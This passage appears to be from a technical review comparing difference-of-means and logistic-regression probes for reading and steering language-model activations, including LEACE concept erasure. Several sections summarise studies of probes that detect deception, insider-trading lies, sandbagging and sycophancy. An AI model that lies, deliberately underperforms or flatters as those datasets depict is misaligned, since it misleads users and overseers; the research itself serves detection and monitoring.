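They also changed the context by fitting the probes on activations at single tokens but testing them on averages over a whole response. Averaging shrinks features that change from token to token much more than features that persist through the response, so the covariance would differ between training and testing even if the kind of lie were the same. This should handicap logistic regression, which relies on the training covariance, yet it still did better than difference of means in the one situation where either probe worked well.

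### A transferable direction can be present but not selected

Deception probes may transfer badly even when they had the necessary information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) fitted logistic regression on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B had an opportunity to lie, then tested the probe in three other settings. In two of them, the model plays a trader who has used inside information and either reports to a manager or answers a direct question about it. In the third, called sandbagging, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks.

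They described each activation by its position along the 100 principal components of the training data, the axes along which those data vary most. They then searched for a small subset of these components on which a probe, still fitted only to the role-playing data, would transfer well.

| Test setting | All activations | Best subset found with test labels | Subset chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
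| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

For the direct question about insider trading, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The searches kept between 8 and 15 components on average. Because the searches used labelled examples from the test setting, their scores are an upper bound on what one could achieve without them.

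Using only the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help. Several of these components tracked surface features, such as whether a reply contained an explicit "No", judging by the examples that scored highest and lowest on them. Components that transferred to more than one setting tended to capture broader behaviour, such as deflecting a question instead of giving details. A language model could therefore choose 19 promising components from their descriptions, without any test data.

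Yoo and Skapars did not test the difference of means, but their findings suggest a limit on both estimators. Changing λ in the regularised family reweights the components of δ by their variance but never removes any. In the two difficult settings, keeping the highest-variance components worked far worse than the search. If variance does not indicate which components transfer, no value of λ is likely to isolate them, and neither end of the family will match a good selection of components.

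Broader training data can make a probe work in more contexts. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes in Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 when tested on the domain they were trained on. But a probe fitted on one kind of lying, in which the instructions invert what counts as the expected answer, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on some ordinary true and false statements. A probe fitted on all the domains together worked well on each of them.

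### What could explain the disagreement

The table lists the comparisons by the factors most likely to matter. It includes Yoo and Skapars because of their penalty, although they tested only one estimator.

| Study | Models | Concept | Shift | Penalty in logistic regression | Better on new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2 7B, 13B, 70B | Truth | Topic and sentence form | Not given | Logistic regression at 7B, about equal at 13B and 70B |
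| Mallen and colleagues | Eight models, 410M to 12B | Correct answers | Easy to hard, Alice to Bob | 0.001 | δ on arithmetic, logistic regression elsewhere |
| *How well do truth probes generalise?* | Llama-2-13B-chat | Truth | Topic and format | Not given | δ has the best single probe, small differences |
| Schouten and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Truth | Added premise | None in the loss | One dataset each |
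| Mishra and colleagues | Four models, 2B to 8B | Medical correctness | Register | C = 1 | δ on clinical notes, otherwise close |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral 24B, Gemma-2 27B | Deception | Kind of lie | Not given, 20 training epochs | Logistic regression |
| Yoo and Skapars | Llama-3.1-8B | Deception | Kind of lie | 10, standardised activations | δ not tested |

The difference of means caught up with logistic regression in Marks and Tegmark's larger models, which suggests that model size matters. The trend does not continue in the other studies, where the difference of means did well in several models below 8 billion parameters but did worse than logistic regression in the two between 24 and 27 billion. But those two are also the only models in which anyone compared the estimators on kinds of lie, so the table cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the concept. Separating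 them requires testing the same datasets on models of several sizes. Marks and Tegmark's study does this, but only for one family of models from 2023.

The type of shift explains little about which estimator transfers better. Adding a premise favoured one estimator on science questions and the other on picture descriptions. Changing the register favoured δ on clinical notes but made little difference on patients' questions. Distance from the training data explains the results somewhat better. Mishra and colleagues measured how well a small language model predicted each rewritten text, and it predicted both clinical notes and colloquial text far less well than the original exam questions. Yet δ had a clear lead only on the notes at the last question token. A text can be unusual without changing the features that a classifier has learned to subtract.

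In theory, a weaker penalty should leave logistic regression more vulnerable to covariance shift. In each of the two studies with a fixed, stated penalty, difference of means did better in some comparisons and logistic regression in others, so the penalty setting alone does not decide the result. The penalty could still be a cause, since the same value can have very different effects on different data. None of these comparisons varied the penalty while holding the model, the data and the shift fixed.

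Covariance shift explains more of the results than any other factor. In the LessWrong comparison, the Fisher discriminant lost its advantage outside its training dataset. Logistic regression lost more than δ did when the register changed, and it also lost more on both of Schouten and colleagues' datasets when a premise was missing. The main exception is the four non-arithmetic tasks in the study by Mallen and colleagues. If the nuisance features kept their directions in those tasks, the same theory would explain why a correction still helped, but this is a guess until someone measures those directions.

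Anyone with labelled activations from the new context can measure the gap between the classes along each probe and the spread within each class, then compare both with their values in the training data. A larger spread along the logistic-regression direction would indicate that the correction had failed. A smaller or reversed gap would point to a confound or a different representation of the concept. AUROC combines the gap and the spread into one number, so the published scores cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations unless they fall below 0.5.

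## Which direction changes the model's output

A direction that works well as a probe may not steer the model well, so researchers also compare the two estimators by steering with each direction and measuring the output. The result depends on both the direction and how far steering moves the activations along it.

### The first comparisons

Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points in LLaMA-7B between how accurately a probe recognised true answers and how often the model gave them. They measured it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They tried to close the gap by steering attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They ranked the heads by how accurately a probe on each one detected true answers, then steered only the highest-ranked heads.

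The experiment compared the probe's weights, the difference of means, and a direction from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs pairs of opposite statements but no labels for which is true. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the difference of means worked best by a clear margin.

Marks and Tegmark fitted most of their directions on statements about cities or numbers, then repeated the comparison on statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". Each prompt showed the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for it to label. They added the direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, or subtracted it if it was true, and measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE.

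The normalised indirect effect (NIE) expresses the change as a fraction of the natural difference between the classes. For false statements it is

NIE = (PD⁻ after steering − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

where PD⁺ and PD⁻ are the average probability differences for unsteered true and false statements. Suppose they are 0.8 and −0.8, and steering raises the false statements to 0.4. The NIE is then 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A value of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. For true statements, the plus and minus signs swap.

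| Fitted on | Estimator | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
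| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

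In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means had a much larger effect than logistic regression in every row, although the two estimators classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model the gap was small, and logistic regression did slightly better at turning true statements false when fitted on cities. Nearly every truth direction scored close to 1 on that test, which left little room for their scores to differ.

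The directions in the last two rows, fitted on likely and unlikely text, were poor truth probes, yet in the 13B model the difference of means had NIEs of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate so strongly among the Spanish statements. If so, a high NIE on these statements does not prove that a direction represents truth. Steering the negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would show whether the direction represents truth or probability. The correlation also does not explain why logistic regression on the same text had almost no effect, and Marks and Tegmark list the result as an open question.

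### The length of the step

A fair comparison requires choosing how far to move along each direction. Marks and Tegmark chose the step length that gives the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. This treats both probes alike but gives the logistic-regression direction a shorter step.

Let ŵ be a vector of length one at an angle φ to the difference of means δ, and let c be the length of the step. The rule requires

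ŵ·(μ⁻ + cŵ) = ŵ·μ⁺

so c = ŵ·δ = ‖δ‖ cos φ. Only part of this step points along δ, and that part has length c cos φ = ‖δ‖ cos²φ. Steering with δ itself moves activations by the full gap between the class means, but steering with a classifier moves them only cos²φ of the way.

| Angle between classifier and δ | Length of step, relative to δ | Movement along δ, as a share of the class gap | Length needed to cover the whole gap |
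|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 97% | 1.02 |
| 34° | 0.83 | 68% | 1.21 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 25% | 2.00 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 3% | 5.76 |

The 34° row shows the Fisher discriminant from the earlier two-dimensional example with an independent nuisance feature. At 80°, a step along the classifier's direction would have to be about 33 times as long as the rule allows to move activations as far along δ as steering with δ does.

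The size of this disadvantage varies between studies. The classifier would cover 96 to 98% of the gap for the nearly parallel compassion directions of Herbster and colleagues, and 64% for their honesty directions in Qwen. The directions at the probe end of the family that Sadeghi and Becker studied are 63° to 76° from δ and would cover only 6 to 21%.

Step length could therefore explain much of the difference in the 13B model. If the effect were proportional to the movement along δ, an angle of about 66° would be enough to reduce the NIE from 0.77 to 0.13. Real effects are rarely proportional, because a model's answer may hardly change until the step reaches a certain length. A test at one step length can't distinguish a direction that doesn't work from one that needs a longer step.

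The rule could also explain why adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements reduced the NIE of the difference of means from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13B model, even though it improved accuracy on the Spanish statements. In that model the two datasets separate in opposite directions, so pooling them cancels much of each mean difference and leaves a short δ, and therefore a short step. In the 70B model both datasets separate in the same direction, and pooling hardly changed the NIE (0.67 and 0.66). Marks and Tegmark did not test this explanation.

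Li and colleagues instead multiplied each direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it, then by a strength α. This also favours δ, because activations usually vary less along a classifier's direction. In the two-dimensional example, a step along the Fisher discriminant would move activations only about half as far along δ as a step along δ itself with the same α. Tuning α separately for each direction would remove that advantage.

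Marks and Tegmark's rule is still valid for their purpose. If a model stored truth along the classifier's direction, closing the gap in the classifier's score should be enough to change the answer, and in the 13B model it wasn't. But someone who wants to steer a model can choose any strength, and needs to know which direction changes the output most for a given amount of disruption.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

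Sadeghi and Becker designed their experiment around that question. They took 14 directions from the regularised family, from the probe end to δ, and steered with each at six strengths. They measured the disruption as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions with and without steering on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. This divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They then compared the effects of all the directions at the strength where each caused the same divergence.

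The experiments used LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the directions were fitted on half of the TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other half. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong answer. For sentiment, the directions were fitted on Yelp reviews. The model was then given the start of a different review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the steering effect was the change in the odds of positive words, such as "great", against negative ones, such as "terrible".

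Reading worked best near λ = τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. The best AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept, while the AUROC at δ was between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to δ, with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

The best truthfulness probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of δ. Step length does not explain this gap, though it might explain the one in Marks and Tegmark. With side effects held equal, directions at the probe end got steps 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as δ's but still steered less well. The earlier rule would have given them steps only 0.25 to 0.46 times as long.

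The result also did not depend on the level of side effect. When Sadeghi and Becker reanalyzed their measurements at levels from a quarter to four times the original, the best steering direction was at 3τ or beyond in every combination.

For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as δ, with 0.99 to 1.11 times its effect. Directions between that probe and δ had 27 to 56% more effect than δ on reviews that Sadeghi and Becker had not used to choose those directions.

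### Using the same text for reading and steering

The sentiment result may depend on a mismatch between the probing and steering texts. The probe used the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase about the overall experience. The mean difference at the end of the longer text may not be the right displacement at the end of the shorter one.

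As a control, Sadeghi and Becker therefore applied the sentiment probe to the steering prompt itself, at the token where steering begins. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that appeared only in the steering prompt. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the effect of δ.

| Concept | Model | Best λ for reading, original texts | Best λ for steering, original texts | Effect at τ, original texts | Effect at τ, matched texts |
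|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the results for sentiment were much closer to those for truthfulness. The direction at τ had 22 to 54% of the effect of δ. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The control also shortened the text used to estimate the directions, so the mismatch may not be the only reason sentiment had differed from truthfulness.

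Truthfulness in Gemma is the exception, because the direction at τ steered better than δ. Removing the instruction had weakened δ from 0.56 to 0.19 on the log-likelihood scale, and had weakened the direction at τ less. The best steering direction, at 3τ to 10τ, was still closer to δ than the best probe was, as in all six combinations.

The same ordering held at other layers. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten layers in each model for both concepts. In 59 of the 60 cases, the best range for steering was further towards δ than the best range for reading, though the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where δ had almost no effect.

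The layer sweep also shows that a good probe is weak evidence that steering will work at the same layer. At layer 28 of LLaMA, the best truthfulness probe still had an AUROC of 0.94, but steering with δ changed the answer margin by only 0.01, compared with 0.46 at layer 10. Sentiment steering, by contrast, was strong in the late layers.

The difference between δ and the probes was smaller for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions to distinguish factual questions that a model could answer from those it couldn't, then steered towards "unknown" and measured the models' written answers. Of the wrong answers that varied under repeated sampling, steering with δ changed 44% in LLaMA, 30% in Qwen and 18% in Gemma to "I don't know" or something similar. The best probe changed 32%, 28% and 18%, and a random direction with the same side effect changed 7%, 9% and 1%. The probe's good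 performance is less surprising because it lay between 3τ and 32τ in the family, a range that overlaps the region where steering worked best for the other concepts.

These experiments answer the objection about step length for the regularised family, but not for trained classifiers outside it. An equal effect on Wikipedia sentences also doesn't guarantee equal disruption in the task.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

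Bajwa and Poesio compared logistic regression with the difference of means for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. They also varied the pooling, which is how the probe combines the tokens of a text. A probe could use only the last token, average over all tokens, or learn how much weight to give each token. Learned weighting, called attention pooling, was available only with logistic regression.

For deception, the model was told to be either honest or deceptive, and its activations were recorded on the same unfinished fact. The high-stakes data consisted of messages about serious and trivial situations. In the sycophancy data, a professor stated a false belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either repeated the error or corrected it. Some non-sycophantic replies agreed with a professor who was right, so that agreement alone would not identify a reply as sycophantic.

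The data for testing the probes came from new sources. The AI Liar dataset pairs identical answers with different background facts, so the same sentence is honest in one case and a lie in the other. The Roleplaying dataset contains different honest and deceptive answers to the same question. The high-stakes test used real conversations, and the sycophancy test replaced the original topics with arithmetic. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

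| Estimator and pooling | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, average | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

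Logistic regression with averaging was the best detector of high stakes. It was also the best detector of deception when Bajwa and Poesio combined the two deception sets, scoring 0.722 against 0.696 for the best difference of means. For sycophancy, the difference of means at the last token was best. The ranking of the estimators depended on the pooling. At the last token, the difference of means did at least as well as logistic regression on all four test sets, but with averaging, logistic regression did better on three of them.

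For steering, they used the two averaged directions and the attention direction, but neither last-token direction. They added each direction to five consecutive layers. To measure the NIE, they gave the model a transcript without the behaviour, applied steering to the transcript only, and then asked a yes-or-no question about whether the behaviour was present. The values here are for a coefficient of +2, twice the step that Marks and Tegmark used.

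| Test set | Difference of means, average | Logistic regression, average | Logistic regression, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, same source | 1.53 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| AI Liar | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Roleplaying | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| High stakes, same source | 1.57 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 1.34 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy, same source | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
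| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.40 | within 0.07 of zero | 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the difference of means steered best, though no direction had much effect on AI Liar. For sycophancy, the difference of means detected best, but the attention direction steered best, and its effect rose steadily with the coefficient. Steering with the difference of means was erratic, with NIEs of −0.53 on the original topics and −0.92 on arithmetic at a coefficient of +1.

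Bajwa and Poesio think pooling explains much of the reversal. The sycophantic and candid replies followed a template and usually differed only in the last word. Averaging over tokens dilutes that difference with tokens that are the same in both classes. The attention probe could learn to put more weight on the answer, and in one example it gave the answer token 38% of the weight. Bajwa and Poesio did not test steering with the last-token difference of means, which was the best sycophancy detector.

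Comparing only the averaged directions supports this explanation. Among these, logistic regression detected sycophancy on arithmetic slightly better than the difference of means did (0.825 to 0.802), while the difference of means had the larger steering effect at +2. This matches the pattern for the other behaviours, although the dip at +1 makes the steering result hard to trust. Computing a difference of means with the attention probe's token weights would compare the estimators without changing the pooling.

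The step-length problem affects this study too, because Bajwa and Poesio scaled their directions in the same way as Marks and Tegmark. Even a coefficient of +2 makes up for the shorter movement along δ only if the angle is below 45°. In four of the seven test sets, averaged logistic regression at +2 had about the same effect as the difference of means at +0.5:

| Test set | Logistic regression at +2 | Difference of means at +0.5 |
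|---|---|---|
| Deception, same source | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Roleplaying | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| High stakes, same source | 1.39 | 1.32 |
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The cos²φ formula predicts a fourfold difference in strength at an angle of 60°. On the two high-stakes sets, the model's text was also about equally coherent at these strengths. Part of the advantage of the difference of means may therefore come from its longer step, although Sadeghi and Becker found a real advantage for truthfulness after controlling for side effects. Step length cannot explain the whole advantage, because logistic regression sometimes moved the answer the wrong way. On AI Liar, its NIE fell steadily from 0.09 at −2 to −0.09 at +2.

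Bajwa and Poesio also used the difference of means to select the layer for detection and the five layers for steering, which favoured that method. The detection and steering layers were far apart for two of the behaviours. High stakes was easiest to detect at layer 20 and sycophancy at layer 19, but both were easiest to steer at layers 6 to 10.

### The model's judgement and its own text

A steered model may judge a transcript differently without behaving differently itself. To test this, Bajwa and Poesio also had the steered model write replies. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 replies per setting for the behaviour and for coherence, each on a scale of 1 to 10.

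On real conversations, the difference of means raised the NIE for high stakes to 1.34, so the model judged trivial conversations to be more serious than it normally judges serious ones. But the rating of its own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On messages like those in the training data, the rating rose more, from 4.08 to 7.54, while both logistic-regression directions raised it to about 5.3.

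For sycophancy, the NIE and the ratings of the model's written replies disagreed. At +1, the difference of means lowered the NIE, so the model was less likely to call a reply sycophantic. But its own replies became extremely sycophantic, with a rating of 9.4 on arithmetic, up from 1.0. They also became much less coherent (4.2, down from 8.2), and at +2 they were completely incoherent. The attention direction had the best NIE but left the sycophancy rating near 1 at every positive strength. The reversal for sycophancy therefore applies to the yes-or-no question and not to the written replies, where only the difference of means produced the behaviour.

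The NIE is a reasonable measure of what information a model uses to assess a text, but it is a poor substitute for reading the output when the goal is to change the model's behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio did not check the ratings against human judgement, but a rise from 1 to 9 is hard to attribute to rater noise.

### Detection without steering

Several studies from 2026 found directions that detect something well but hardly steer the model, including difference-of-means directions as well as those from logistic regression. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Both methods separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but steering with the difference of means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

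A different direction did induce refusals. Galeone and colleagues computed it by taking the model's output weights for words that typically begin a refusal and subtracting the weights for words that begin an ordinary answer. Its cosine similarity with the difference of means was −0.06, so the two were almost at right angles. The difference of means had captured how questions about real and invented places differ, but that difference did not determine whether the model refused.

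Gemma normally wraps JSON, a common data format, in extra formatting marks. A single direction, built from the output weights of the two possible opening symbols, detected which format the model would use, and adding it removed the marks every time. Even in this case, a direction computed from the activations was nearly perpendicular to this one.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They used logistic regression to detect wrong answers, with modest AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, and a difference of means to steer. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers at any of six strengths. The task was hard because steering towards "correct" cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and the smallest models answered only about one question in ten correctly.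 They also steered at only one layer and one token.

Steering can fail simply because the direction is added at only one layer. When *Stories in Space* (2026) added the weights of a linear probe at a single layer, the model's behaviour did not change. Probes at later layers showed that the added signal disappeared within a few layers, which the paper attributes to the model repairing its own activations. Adding the weights across a range of layers did change the output.

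In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) found a case where classifier weights were slightly more useful than mean differences. They inserted an error into Gemma-2-9B's written reasoning and observed whether the model ignored it, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. Linear probes predicted the outcome with AUROCs of up to 0.85 for ignoring the error and 0.78 for following it. But steering along a single logistic-regression direction did no better than steering along random ones.

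When the model was then steered with eight directions at once, directions taken from a classifier's weights changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had followed the error. A set built from the difference of means and the main axes of variation within the error-following class did not have this effect. The classifier's advantage appeared only at the strongest settings. With only 57 cases, the true rate could be from 15 to 37%.

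## Why the better classifier is often the weaker steering direction

The difference of means, δ, often steers a model better than the weights of a classifier that detects the concept more accurately, and step length explains only part of the gap. There are three main explanations. First, classifier weights are chosen to detect a concept, whereas steering requires the change in activations that the concept produces. Second, a theorem by Nora Belrose shows that δ is the safest direction when we don't know how the model uses the concept. Third, a classifier can put most of its weight on directions that the model does not use and along which the activations hardly vary.

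### Weights and displacements

A classifier's weights w turn an activation into a score, while a displacement δ turns one activation into another. Both have the same number of entries, so w can also be added to an activation, but the two transform differently under a change of coordinates. If every activation h becomes Ah, for an invertible matrix A, then δ becomes Aδ, while w must become (Aᵀ)⁻¹w to keep the scores the same. The two rules agree for every vector only if A is a rotation or a reflection.

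Sadeghi and Becker used this distinction to move directions from one model to another. They fitted linear maps in both directions between the two models' activations on neutral text. They carried displacements over with the map from the first model to the second, and probes with the transpose of the map from the second to the first. Each kind of vector worked well in the second model only when it was moved by its own method.

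Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe's weights w to an activation a "type mismatch". They studied the final layer, where the probability of each word depends on the dot product between the activation and that word's output vector. Adding w favours every word whose output vector lines up with w, including words unrelated to the concept. In one test, they steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after a phrase ending "US taxpayers to build and". Adding w moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" before moving it to "maintains".

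Their alternative, dual steering, solves C·d = w for a displacement d, where C is the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current word probabilities. It takes a small step along d, recomputes C and repeats. They prove that, of all activations with a given probe score, dual steering's target changes the model's word probabilities least. In their experiments, dual steering changed the probabilities of unrelated words less than plain addition did.

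Plain addition still produced the target concept, so the mismatch explains side effects better than it explains weak steering. Adding a difference of mean activations also caused little leakage for several concepts, although it could reorder unrelated words. The experiments used mean differences as probes instead of trained classifiers. The theory also covers only the final layer, while most steering is done in middle layers.

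### If the model's readout were known

This argument faces a serious objection. Suppose the later layers detect the concept by computing a score β·h. A step of length a along a unit vector u changes that score by a(β·u). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is largest when u points along β, so the most effective direction per unit of length would be a weight vector rather than a displacement.

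But the weights w of a trained probe need not resemble β, because training fits them to separate labelled activations and uses no information about the later layers. The table shows how much this matters in the earlier two-dimensional example with an independent nuisance feature, where δ lies along the first axis and the Fisher discriminant is 34° away from it, on the opposite side from the nuisance. It gives the effect of a step along each direction, scaled so that 1 is the largest effect any step of the same length could have. The AUROC measures how well the model's own readout would separate the classes.

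| Model's readout | AUROC of the readout | Step along δ | Step along Fisher discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° from δ, on the nuisance's side | 0.64 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| 30° from δ, on the nuisance's side | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| δ itself | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fisher discriminant | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 60° from δ, on the other side | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The objection holds for the last two rows. If the model reads the concept as well as any linear score can, the best probe is also the best steering direction, and δ is 17% less effective. But in the first row, steering along the probe moves the readout slightly in the wrong direction, while steering along δ has half of the maximum possible effect.

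Sadeghi and Becker tested how well movement along δ alone explains steering. If only this movement mattered, a direction's effect would be proportional to the step length times the direction's cosine similarity with δ. At equal side effects, this assumption correctly predicted the location of the best steering range for all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness at λ = 10τ, it predicted 0.74 times the effect of δ in LLaMA and 0.79 times in Qwen, and they measured 0.74 and 0.80.

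The prediction was too low in other cases. For truthfulness in Gemma at the same λ, the prediction was 0.53 and the measurement 1.07. They attribute this to a large component of Gemma's δ that neither detects the concept nor steers. For sentiment in Qwen at 100τ, the prediction was 1.19 and the measurement 1.51, so movement at right angles to δ must have helped.

### A guarantee when the readout is unknown

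Belrose's theorem, in a post for the research group EleutherAI, covers the case where β is unknown. It also allows for imperfect labels. For example, a dataset about truth may contain human misconceptions, or the model may use a related concept instead of truth. The theorem assumes only that the model's readout, β·h + b, predicts the labels slightly better than a constant would.

A linear predictor is admissible if its expected loss on the labels is lower than that of the best constant prediction. The loss must be convex and must never increase as the score of a positive example rises or the score of a negative example falls. Logistic loss meets these conditions. With balanced labels, the best constant prediction has a logistic loss of about 0.693, so a linear predictor with a loss of 0.69 is admissible.

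The weights of every admissible predictor satisfy β·δ > 0. To prove this, let m⁺ and m⁻ be the average scores of the positive and negative examples, so that β·δ = m⁺ − m⁻. Suppose that β·δ ≤ 0, and choose a number m with m⁺ ≤ m ≤ m⁻.

1. Replace every score with the average for its class. Because the loss is convex, the expected loss cannot rise.
2. Raise the positive class's score from m⁺ to m and lower the negative class's score from m⁻ to m. Neither change can increase the loss.
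3. Every example now has the same score. The original loss was therefore at least as high as that of a constant, so the predictor was not admissible.

Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 becomes admissible after a suitable rescaling and shift. For logistic loss, adding a small multiple of β·h to the best constant predictor reduces the loss at a rate initially proportional to β·δ. Strongly penalised logistic regression points along δ for the same reason.

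These two results determine the safest steering direction. We can write β = bδ + q, where q is orthogonal to δ. Admissibility makes b positive but lets q point in any direction orthogonal to δ. A unit step along δ therefore always increases the readout, by b‖δ‖.

Now consider a unit vector u with a component u⊥ at right angles to δ. The readout β = bδ − ku⊥ can be made admissible for any k, because β·δ is still positive. Its response to a step along u is

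β·u = b(δ·u) − k‖u⊥‖²

which is negative when k is large enough. For every direction except δ, there is therefore an admissible readout that the step pushes the wrong way.

The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. Since b can be arbitrarily small, δ may have almost no effect. The worst case also includes readouts that are barely better than chance, which a well-trained model may not have. The guarantee applies only to the true δ. An estimate from a small sample contains an error perpendicular to δ, and that error could in principle reverse the effect.

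The assumption of a linear readout fails in at least one of the earlier experiments. When Bajwa and Poesio steered with the difference of means for sycophancy, the model became less likely to call a reply sycophantic at a coefficient of +1 and more likely at +2. With a linear readout, doubling the coefficient would double the change in the score rather than reverse it.

The model's decision must also depend on something that the labels predict. Galeone and colleagues perfectly separated questions about real places from questions about invented ones, but the direction that made Gemma refuse was almost perpendicular to δ. If that direction approximates the readout for refusal, the effect guaranteed by the theorem is tiny at best.

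### What it takes to remove a concept

By the same results, a linear classifier can detect a concept if and only if the class means differ. When they differ, δ itself can serve as an admissible predictor. If the means are equal, δ is zero, so no β has a positive product with it and no linear predictor beats a constant. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves this equivalence for any number of classes.

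An edit of the form Ph + b removes all the linear information about a concept exactly when P maps the covariance between the activations and the label to zero. For a binary label, this covariance is a multiple of δ, so the condition becomes Pδ = 0.

Removing a classifier's direction does not generally meet the condition. In the two-dimensional example, the coordinate left after projecting out the Fisher discriminant still separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 after projecting out δ.

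LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that meets the condition with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. For a binary concept, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where w is the Fisher discriminant and μ is the overall mean. The Fisher discriminant estimates how much of the concept is present, and δ is the direction in which the edit moves the activation. In the example, LEACE has a mean squared change of 1.38, compared with 2.69 for projecting out δ.

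A second post from EleutherAI shows that the smallest edit is even simpler when each example's label is known and the classes are balanced. It subtracts δ/2 from every positive example and adds δ/2 to every negative one, which is the same operation as steering. EleutherAI warns that this edit can leave nonlinear traces of the label. Neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

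Equal class means also leave other information in place. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to chest X-ray representations to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. They tried to preserve the diagnosis of a collapsed lung, which is strongly associated with chest tubes. Tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, and the diagnosis became harder to predict. Equalising the means within each diagnosis group recovered most of the lost accuracy.

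*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compares mean-based and classifier-based methods of erasing grammatical information from BERT, an older language model, by measuring how often the model still predicts the right word. The classifier-based method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, projects its weights out of the model's representations, and repeats. The mean-based method, mean projection, removes one direction per class, which is the mean of that class minus the mean of the others.

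Without any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94%. The last column shows its accuracy after the same number of random projections.

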